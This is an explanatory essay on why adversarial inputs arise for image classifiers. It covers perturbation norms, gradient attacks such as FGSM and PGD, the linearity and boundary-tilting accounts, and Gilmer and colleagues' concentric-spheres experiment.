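# High-dimensional geometry and the near-inevitability of adversarial inputs

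## Adversarial inputs and what it means to call them inevitable

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph that an image classifier, a program that gives pictures labels such as "car" or "ostrich", labels correctly. An attacker then shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier returns a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have found such inputs for deep neural networks, simple linear models and older kernel methods, including models that make very few mistakes on ordinary pictures.

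One family of explanations attributes these errors to high dimension. A picture takes thousands of numbers to describe, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, distances and volumes behave in ways that intuition from two or three dimensions doesn't predict. Some researchers go further and argue that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier must have adversarial inputs. Judging that argument requires definitions of "close", "error" and "inevitable", because each has more than one meaning in this literature.

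### Images as points, and two ways to measure a change

An image can be written as a list of brightness values, which makes it a point in space with one coordinate per value. A 32×32 colour image has three values per pixel, so it has 3,072 coordinates. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528. If each value runs from 0 to 1, every possible image lies inside the unit cube in n dimensions, where n is the number of coordinates. A classifier gives a label to every point in that cube, most of which look like television static. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats a classifier simply as a way of dividing the cube into regions, one per label. The points that a classifier labels wrongly make up its error set.

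How close a point lies to the error set depends on how distance is measured. The change to the image, δ, is a list of n numbers. Its l2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its l∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) explain in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that the l2 norm stays small when many pixels change a little and grows when a few change a lot, while a limit on the l∞ norm caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels that may change. A third measure, l0, counts the changed coordinates. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed in whichever norm the experimenter has chosen. All the points within that limit form a ball around the original image, or a small cube in the l∞ case. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to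 Emergence*, stresses that such a ball models what the attacker may do and is not a full theory of what looks similar to a person. It is still useful because it lets two laboratories test the same thing.

### Some facts about high dimension

If each of an image's n coordinates changes by ε, the total change has l∞ norm ε and l2 norm ε√n. The gap between the two norms grows with the size of the image, so a change to a large image can have a small l∞ norm but a large l2 norm.

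For scale, two points picked at random in the unit cube lie about √(n/6) apart, because their squared difference averages 1/6 in each coordinate. Photographs are not random points of the cube, since neighbouring pixels tend to match, so this figure describes the space and not the typical distance between two photographs. The table uses steps of 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

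| Image | Coordinates n | Distance between random points, √(n/6) | l2 length of an 8-step change to every coordinate | Change per coordinate, in steps, when an l2 length of 1 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 11.4 | 0.88 | 9.1 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 22.6 | 1.74 | 4.6 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 158 | 12.2 | 0.66 |

On the large image, an l2 change of length 12, spread evenly, shifts each value by only 3%, which is barely visible. An evenly spread change of length 1 shifts each value by less than the file format can store. Pushing a single coordinate from 0 to 1 gives the largest possible l∞ norm, 1, but its l2 length is also only 1, shorter than that of the faint 8-step change on even the 32×32 image. The l2 length of the 8-step change is about 8% of the distance between random points at any image size, because both grow as √n, while a fixed l2 budget covers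 a shrinking share of that distance as n grows. The claim that adversarial inputs get closer in high dimension can therefore be true in one norm and false in the other for the same changes.

Two random directions in high dimension are also nearly perpendicular. Wegner (2021) derives this in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* for vectors with n coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each vector has length close to √n, and the dot product of two such vectors averages zero, with a typical size of √n. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine with a typical size of about 1/√n. For n = 3,072 this is 0.018, which puts the angle within about a degree of 90°.

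In the second half of Wegner's calculation, the dot product of a random vector of length √n with a fixed vector of length 1 has a typical size of 1, however large n is. So random noise of length √n moves an image only about one unit along any direction chosen in advance, while an attacker who knows the direction can move the image √n units along it. That is about 55 times as far for a 32×32 colour image and 388 times as far for a 224×224 one.

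### How an attacker looks for an error

Neural networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the right label. The loss depends on the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) and on the input. During training the images stay fixed, and the optimiser follows the gradient with respect to the weights downhill. An attacker holds the weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the input, the input gradient, uphill. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both into one expression:

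min over weights θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over changes δ within budget of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is training against it.

The standard way to search for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, ascends the gradient. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the image and computes the input gradient there. Under an l∞ budget, each coordinate then moves by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. If a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, the attacker projects it back to that limit. The attacker then repeats the process from the new point. For example, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran 20 such steps, each a quarter of the budget, from three random starts per image and kept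 the worst result. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so PGD could easily have worked badly. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the peaks had nearly the same height, though they were far apart and at angles close to 90° to one another. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradients don't lead to. PGD has since become the usual benchmark, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). But it overestimates robustness when a defence hides or scrambles the gradient without removing the errors, which is called gradient masking. Durgule recounts that many models that had looked reliable did much worse when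 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks.

### Three definitions of an adversarial input

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that the literature compares the model's answer at the changed point with one of three labels. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed one, h the model's label and c the true label.

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model's answer flips, and the truth plays no part.
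- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The changed point lies in the error set.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model no longer gives the label of the original.

The three definitions coincide if the model classified x correctly and the change was too small to alter the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and faint changes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

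In theory, robustness measured by prediction change can differ greatly from robustness measured by error region. Diochnos and colleagues study rules over strings of random bits that answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits, and the learned rule lists those 5 and 95 more. Both rules answer "no" on almost every random string. The learned rule looks very robust by prediction change, because an attacker must set all 100 bits to 1 to flip its answer, which takes about 50 changes. But it is fragile by error region, because the attacker can produce an error by setting only the 5 bits in the true rule to 1, which takes two or three changes on average. The true rule then answers "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

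The definitions differ even more for a perfect classifier. Its error set is empty, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial inputs at any distance. Under the other two it can have many, because a small change can move an image near a true class boundary to the other side. A theorem about the error region therefore applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues compare the changed input's label with the original input's class, so their results also cover perfect classifiers. However, every "adversarial" input of a perfect classifier is then one whose true label has changed too.

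### Three claims that "inevitable" can run together

Calling adversarial inputs inevitable may mean that, for a particular model, most natural inputs have an error within the budget, that an ordinary gradient search will find that error, or that no classifier for this kind of data could avoid such errors. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

A successful attack settles the first two for that input, since finding an error proves that it exists. Zhao notes that when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed an error, and that only a certificate, a mathematical proof that no point within the budget changes the answer, rules errors out. Certificates are hard to get. An early attempt bounded how much each layer of a network can stretch a small change. For AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, the bounds for its eight layers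 multiply to roughly 790,000, far too loose to exclude anything.

Diochnos and colleagues point out that all three definitions require only that a nearby adversarial input exist, and that finding it might be computationally infeasible. Shafahi and colleagues raise the same possibility, because the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow if the classifier's output is flat around an image.

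The third claim is by far the strongest, and no number of successful attacks can establish it. Even if attacks succeeded against every network trained so far, the cause might be poor training. Proving the claim requires a theorem about all classifiers, and one sufficiently robust classifier would refute it. The claim is also meaningless until someone specifies the data, the norm and the maximum perturbation size. For example, an attacker allowed an l2 perturbation of size √n can move between any two points of the n-dimensional unit cube, so every classifier that uses more than one label is trivially vulnerable. For similar reasons, Shafahi and colleagues conclude in "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" that the question is "ill-posed".

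### From rare pockets to geometry

Serban and colleagues date the first publication on attacks against learned classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and co-workers, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. This was before anyone was asking how small the edit could be.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Biggio and co-workers demonstrated similar attacks the same year. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, measured by l2 distance, that would make a network give an image a chosen label. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, trading off the size of the change against the loss for the chosen label. This worked on every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet label various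 photographs "ostrich" with an average change of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest values.

On MNIST, a set of 28×28 handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought two small networks from near-perfect accuracy to zero. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only about 5% of the digits. The adversarial changes also carried over between models. Changes made for one network and enlarged to 0.1 caused errors 43% of the time in a second network trained on entirely different digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

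Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that the errors sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that are everywhere, much as the rational numbers have total length zero yet lie arbitrarily close to every point on the line. The analogy can't be exact, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its input, so any clear-cut error has a small ball of errors around it and the error set has some volume. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often such inputs occur. Their explanation also makes it surprising that adversarial inputs carry over from one network to another, since there is no obvious reason why two networks should have their pockets in the same places.

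In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) abandoned the idea that adversarial inputs lie in small pockets. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They argued that the networks are too linear, so that many tiny changes, each pushing the output the same way, add up to a larger effect when there are more coordinates. On this view, errors fill broad regions that lie in a predictable direction, and networks that have learned similar weights share them.

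The linear account concerns how particular models respond. Around 2018 several groups, beginning with Gilmer and co-workers' study of data on two concentric spheres, tried to find an explanation that does not depend on the model. They relied on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all probability lies close to any set that is not tiny. If that holds for the data, even a simply shaped error set with a small share of the probability lies close to almost all of the data.

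*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributed adversarial inputs to "non-robust features" in the data rather than to high-dimensional space. Networks that use these features are learning real patterns that predict the label, but people can't make sense of the patterns and small changes can upset them. The cause is still disputed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks get easier as image resolution rises, and that real image classes violate the assumptions of most of the concentration theorems. They don't settle whether the cause is the interaction between high-dimensional geometry and the data or the networks' architecture.

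## The argument from linearity and the tests of it

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy began with a linear classifier, which is about the simplest kind there is. It multiplies each of the input's n coordinates by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a label from the sign of the resulting score, w·x + b. The boundary between its two labels is flat and leaves no room for hidden pockets of error, so any adversarial inputs it has must have a simpler cause.

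### Many small changes and one large sum

Suppose an attacker adds a change η to the input. The score becomes w·x + b + w·η, so it shifts by w·η. Under an l∞ budget of ε, each entry of η can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the attacker gets the most out of each entry by matching the sign of its weight. The best change is therefore η = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) is a list of +1s and −1s, and it shifts the score by

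ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. (To push the score down, the attacker reverses every sign.) Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the l∞ norm of this change stays at ε however many coordinates the input has, while the shift grows with n. They chose the l∞ norm because a sensible classifier shouldn't react to differences too small for the image file to record.

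A perturbation flips the label only if it shifts the score by more than the score's absolute value. In the l∞ norm, the distance from an input x to the boundary is therefore |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A linear classifier is fragile when this distance is small, which a large sum alone doesn't guarantee. The argument isn't specific to pixels, and the same sum can be taken over a network's weights instead of its inputs.

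### Why the growth is √n and not n

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the shift can grow in proportion to n, which is right only if the average weight m stays the same as n rises. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) that m usually shrinks as n rises. Engineers start a network from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs each neuron receives, because otherwise the signal would grow or shrink from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√n, and the sizes of n weights add up to about √n.

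For example, if the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and the input's coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has a typical size of 1 at any n. The average absolute weight is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.8/√n, so the attacker's change shifts the score by about 0.8ε√n. Random noise that moves each coordinate up or down by ε with equal probability mostly cancels out and shifts the score by about ε. The table shows the result for ε = 0.01.

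| Coordinates n | Shift from the chosen change | Typical shift from random noise | Labels the chosen change can flip | Labels the noise flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3,072 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 34% | 0.3% |
| 150,528 | 3.1 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.3% |

Between the last two rows, n rises 49-fold but the shift rises only sevenfold. The percentages are for an untrained classifier, whose scores cluster around zero. Training pushes scores away from zero, which makes labels harder to flip unless the weights grow too.

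The growth also depends on the norm. An attacker with a fixed l2 budget of 1 can shift this score by at most the length of w, which is about 1 for any n. High dimension helps the attacker here only because a fixed l∞ budget allows changes whose l2 length grows as √n.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the calculation to deep networks. A change within an l∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient. They proved that this sum grows like √n in networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones), almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes standard random starting weights and doesn't cover networks with shortcut connections between layers.

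To test whether training removes the effect, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, to as much as 256×256. They did this by copying neighbouring pixels, which added coordinates but no information. They then trained similar networks, with equal numbers of parameters, at each size. After ordinary training, the summed gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and so did the networks' vulnerability, while their accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Training against PGD weakened this growth, and enough of it removed the growth entirely, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

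In this experiment, the vulnerability comes from the networks rather than the pictures. When one pixel becomes 64 copies, a linear classifier can compute the same score by giving each copy 1/64 of the old weight, which leaves the sum of the absolute weights unchanged. Standard starting weights shrink only by a factor of √64, or 8, so that sum starts out about 8 times larger.

A similar experiment on linear classifiers had the opposite result. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and added a little noise. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Both SVMs got 2.7% of test digits wrong. Making them misclassify 99% took an l2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for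 the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that the score w·x grows with n as fast as the attacker's shift, so the ratio between them stays constant. That holds if the weights follow the shapes in the data, as the SVMs' weights did, because the pixels of a real 7 then all move the score in the same direction. With random weights, the image's own contributions largely cancel while the attacker's don't, so the shift grows relative to the score as √n. Neither experiment supports the claim that more dimensions always mean more vulnerability.

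### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues put the input gradient in its place, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ the input gradient. The attack takes one pass forwards through the network and one backwards. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, no change within the budget does more damage. For a deep network that is true only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had a reason to expect something like this. Engineers favour components such as ReLUs and maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to train.

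With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST digits, the attack made a softmax classifier (the linear model for more than two classes) misclassify 99.9% of them. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87% of images at ε = 0.1. These results are from 2014, on small networks, and the MNIST perturbation is large. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this size on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits.

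They also moved one digit along its attack direction and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the errors covered one continuous range rather than isolated points. This is good evidence against the "pockets" account, although the plot covers only one image.

Another test measured how often different models make the same mistake. On attacked digits that both the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular stored points, matched the maxout network's wrong label 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that much of what deep networks learn resembles a linear classifier, but granted that this resemblance doesn't explain every shared mistake.

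The success of a one-step attack shows that the gradient at the image is still a useful guide some distance away. But it doesn't prove that the network is linear, since the attack would also work on a curved function that keeps rising in roughly the same direction.

### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues next trained a maxout network on equal parts clean and FGSM-altered digits, generating new alterations as the weights changed. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A larger network's error on clean digits also fell, from 1.14% to 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error under FGSM at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. This may be because random noise barely changes the score, as the table above shows, so the network seldom trains on hard examples.

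The 17.9% is the error rate under the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. A stronger attack might have found more errors but not fewer, so at least 17.9% of the digits have an error within the budget, and 82.1% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Later work suggests the true share could be much higher. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) recounts how multi-step attacks went on to beat FGSM, which showed that ordinary classifiers are not entirely linear over the distances that matter. One-step training can also end in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but multi-step attacks still defeat it almost every time. The errors are still within the budget, but the gradient at the image no longer points to them.

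One remedy for catastrophic overfitting makes the network *more* linear, which is awkward for a theory that attributes adversarial inputs to linearity. Rocamora and co-workers' method picks two random points within the perturbation budget and a third point on the line between them. It then penalises the network if the loss at the third point differs from a linear interpolation of the losses at the other two. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, reports that this penalty reduces catastrophic overfitting even with large budgets and long training.

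Networks that resist attack also tend to be straighter on the same measure. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares an ordinary network with two robustly trained ones on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the robust networks' departure from linearity is about a hundred times smaller. This somewhat overstates how much straighter they are, because the measure squares a difference in loss. Making the whole loss surface ten times shallower would reduce the measure a hundredfold without making the surface any straighter relative to its slope.

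Even so, the original linearity hypothesis was badly named. A steep slope that keeps its direction helps the attacker, but a linear function is hard to attack if its slope is gentle.

### How straight networks are between an image and an error

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested linearity directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where some unit switches on or off. Their algorithm, ExactLine, works layer by layer to calculate every switching point along a straight line between two inputs, including those that checking only sampled points could miss. They ran it on lines from test images to their FGSM-altered versions, and on lines from the same images in random directions.

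They reasoned that if the linear account were right, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same flat piece. But the lines from images to their adversarial versions crossed many pieces, usually more than lines in a random direction did. The median ratio of pieces crossed in the attack direction to pieces crossed in a random direction was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. For about a quarter of the MNIST lines, the attack direction crossed no more pieces than the random one.

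Counting pieces is weak evidence by itself, because the gradient may hardly change from one piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur noted that the linear account needs only a *reasonably* constant gradient, so they compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each piece along the way. The average difference was more than 250%. This is the strongest numerical evidence against the hypothesis. A few images where the starting gradient is close to zero can inflate an average of percentages, but that alone is unlikely to explain a figure this large.

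Melamed and colleagues tested different networks and found that they behaved much more linearly. They divided the path from an image to the edge of the budget into 100 steps and measured how much the gradient had changed at each step, relative to its original length. The gradient hardly changed along random directions. Small changes accumulated along attack directions, but a straight-line extrapolation from the image still stayed close to the network's actual scores. The average change was nearly the same for CIFAR-100 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, as for ImageNet images, which have 150,528.

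All the networks in this experiment came from a leaderboard of robust models, so their straightness may come from robust training. Sotoudeh and Thakur had found up to five times fewer pieces in robustly trained networks. The comparison across dimensions is also loose, since the two networks had different designs and the ImageNet budget was half as large. Proofs show that networks with random weights are nearly linear over such distances, and *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a related theorem for a trained network, but these results don't cover the ordinary image classifiers that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

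### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also challenged the hypothesis with a linear classifier that has no adversarial inputs. Their artificial images are 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and at that point a person couldn't name the class either. The classifier has 10,000 inputs, and the sum of its absolute weights is large, but its scores are large enough relative to that sum that small changes to the pixels can't change the class.

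One proposal is that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because of where their decision boundaries lie. Real data vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data barely vary, the classifier can still label almost everything correctly, but the boundary is closer to every data point.

Suppose two classes lie one unit on either side of a boundary. If the boundary tilts by 81° towards a direction in which the data don't vary, every point keeps its label, but its distance to the boundary falls from 1 to cos 81°, or about 0.16. At 89.9° the distance is under 0.002. If the data vary slightly in that direction, the tilt still does little harm to accuracy. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variance in that direction is a millionth of that in the main direction, and increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes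 the labels of only 0.2% of the points.

Overfitting can produce such a lean. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise and trained two SVMs. They measured each one's lean against a boundary that separates the average images of the two classes. The SVM with regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, leaned by about 3°. The other, which had to fit every training image including the noise, leaned by about 87°. Faint, speckled changes much like those that fool deep networks were enough to fool it. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the lean from about 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest in between.

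One extreme case used digit data rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, a standard step before training. The resulting SVM misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but its boundary lay about 10⁻¹⁸ from the images in pixel distance.

Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that high dimension and a linear response are not enough to cause adversarial inputs. But a tilted boundary is still flat, and tilting it requires spare directions with little variance. Images with thousands of correlated pixels have many such directions. Their account is best read as explaining why the score can be so small compared with the weights, a question Goodfellow and colleagues had left open.

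The account is still a hypothesis for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a curved version of tilting occurs in them, but admitted that they didn't know how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested regularisation on small deep networks. They trained four-layer networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights, and attacked them with FGSM. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so more weight decay didn't consistently protect the networks, but their confidence differed clearly. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is related to the high confidence of the errors, but that they couldn't attribute the errors themselves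 to it. The test is weaker than it looks, because weight decay changes the size of the weights, not how linear the network is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss but none of the network's decisions.

### Which version of the hypothesis survives

The strict version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on one flat piece of the network, is false for the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured. But an attacker doesn't need it. For any score f that varies smoothly or in flat pieces,

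f(x + η) − f(x) = the average of ∇f·η along the straight path from x to x + η.

If η is built from the signs of the gradient at x, the attack works only if the later gradients agree with those signs on balance, and in high dimension even slight agreement has a large effect. Suppose that partway along the path the gradient has gained an extra component that is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient and unrelated to its signs. By Sotoudeh and Thakur's measure, the gradient has changed by 250%. With 3,072 coordinates of the kind in the table, the original component still contributes about 44ε times its own length to the slope along the path. The extra component adds or subtracts only about 2.5ε times that length, so it weakens the attack very little at most.

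An attack could therefore work almost as well as on a linear model despite a 250% change in the gradient, or it could fail because the change reversed the gradient's original signs. A better test would measure how much of the gradient still points along the attack, rather than how far the gradient moves.

The best evidence for the weaker version comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods, including gradient penalties and one-step and multi-step adversarial training, and attacked them all with PGD. Regardless of training method, a network's vulnerability followed the average size of its input gradient almost exactly. However, they limited the perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, just over one brightness step, and most functions are nearly linear over so short a distance. With larger perturbations, multi-step attacks do better than single-step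 ones, which couldn't happen if the gradient never changed direction.

I think the linearity argument is best stated as the claim that a network is vulnerable where its input gradient is large compared with the right label's lead over its rivals, and keeps roughly the same direction far enough to erase that lead. This explains how the errors arise and why a simple search finds so many of them, but it doesn't imply that they are unavoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that is flat around every training image and still separates the classes. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

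## A controlled experiment with two concentric spheres

Nobody can write down a rule that separates photographs of cats from all others, so it is hard to tell how far a trained network is from the robust function it could have learned. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* by inventing a task with a known perfect answer.

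### The task and the attack

The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space. Half of them lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The experimenter generates each point by drawing 500 independent values from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3, which makes every position on the sphere equally likely. A classifier that measured a point's distance from the centre and compared it with 1.15 would never be wrong. The choice of 1.3 was arbitrary, and Gilmer and colleagues didn't study in detail how the results depend on it.

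People can dispute whether an altered photograph still belongs to the data. Several defences of the time assumed that adversarial images lie off the "data manifold", the thin region of pixel space that real pictures occupy. To test this idea, Gilmer and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps of size 0.01, rescaling the point to its original length after every step. The point therefore stays on its sphere, keeps its true label, and is as likely a draw from the data as the starting point, so any error the attack finds is an ordinary test point that the classifier gets wrong. They stopped at the first error to estimate the distance to the nearest one, and ran all 1,000 steps to see how bad the errors could get.

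### Errors too rare to sample

Gilmer and colleagues trained the first network, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs each, on 50 million points. They then tested it on 20 million new points, half from each sphere, and it made no errors. If its true error rate on the inner sphere were 3 in 10 million, it would have had only about a 5% chance of classifying all 10 million inner-sphere points correctly.

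The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are usually about √2, or 1.41, apart. Among 10,000 random points, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. So the average distance to an error was about a seventh of the distance between the closest pair.

Gilmer and colleagues also plotted the network's decision boundary on flat slices through the centre of the spheres. On a slice in random directions, the boundary was almost exactly the circle midway between the spheres. When one of the directions pointed at a worst-case error, the boundary bulged so far that the network confidently assigned points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere. On a slice through two such errors, the network misclassified the entire circle belonging to the outer sphere. Random sampling misses these regions because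 they take up a tiny share of a 499-dimensional surface.

The network's loss on fresh points was below 10⁻⁹, so overfitting to a small training set can't explain its errors. The average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.18 while the loss kept falling.

Networks trained the same way in each multiple of 10 from 10 to 90 dimensions reached a point where the attack found no errors from any of 100 starting points. In 100 dimensions, the attack found errors at an average distance of about 0.7. Its failure in lower dimensions doesn't prove that those networks made no errors.

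### A network with readable axes

To find out exactly where a network is wrong, Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler one that suits the task. Its single hidden layer squares its inputs instead of passing them through ReLUs, and its output is the sum of the squares, multiplied by a constant and shifted by another. After a rotation of the input x into new coordinates z, the boundary of this "quadratic network" is

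α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1.

This boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which reaches a distance of 1/√αᵢ from the centre along axis i. The network classifies every point correctly only if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres. It must therefore reach between 1 and 1.3 along every axis, so every αᵢ must lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If any αᵢ is above 1, part of the inner sphere sticks out of the ellipsoid, and if any is below 0.59, part of the outer sphere falls inside it. We can therefore tell whether any errors exist by checking the 500 coefficients, without searching for misclassified points.

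The quadratic network got all 500 coefficients right when it was trained on an unlimited supply of points. When it was trained on a fixed set of one million, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while the caption of the accompanying figure gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The argument holds with either pair of numbers.

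A network can have most of its coefficients αᵢ wrong and still classify points correctly, because the errors cancel. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum of the αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so this weighted average is close to the plain average. If the coefficients that are too high balance those that are too low, nearly every point falls on the correct side of the decision boundary.

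The error rate follows from the way the points are made. If u₁, …, uₙ are the normal values behind a point on the inner sphere, the network gets that point wrong when

(α₁ − 1)u₁² + … + (αₙ − 1)uₙ² > 0.

For large n this sum is roughly normal, with mean μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². The error rate is therefore about Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an accurate network, μ is negative and its magnitude is several times σ.

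Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. Then μ is −100 and σ is about 14, which gives an error rate on the inner sphere of about 8 in 10 trillion. The error rate on the outer sphere is slightly lower. An attacker, however, knows which axes have which coefficient. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length on the axes with coefficient 1.2, and the network misclassifies it once that share reaches three quarters. A rotation of 15° is enough, and it moves the point by 0.26. Almost every point on the inner sphere is therefore 0.26 from an error, although random testing would probably never find one.

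Gilmer and colleagues calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could even ignore 62% of the coordinates and still reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. They also trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on 2,000-dimensional spheres. A quadratic network needs at least 2,000 hidden units to separate these spheres perfectly, but this one's estimated error rates were only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

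### Training away from a perfect solution

In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with every coefficient in the right range. At that point it gave inner points a 0.0016 probability of being on the outer sphere and outer points a 0.9994 probability. As training continued, the average loss on test points fell, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly and the number of wrong coefficients grew. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find errors again.

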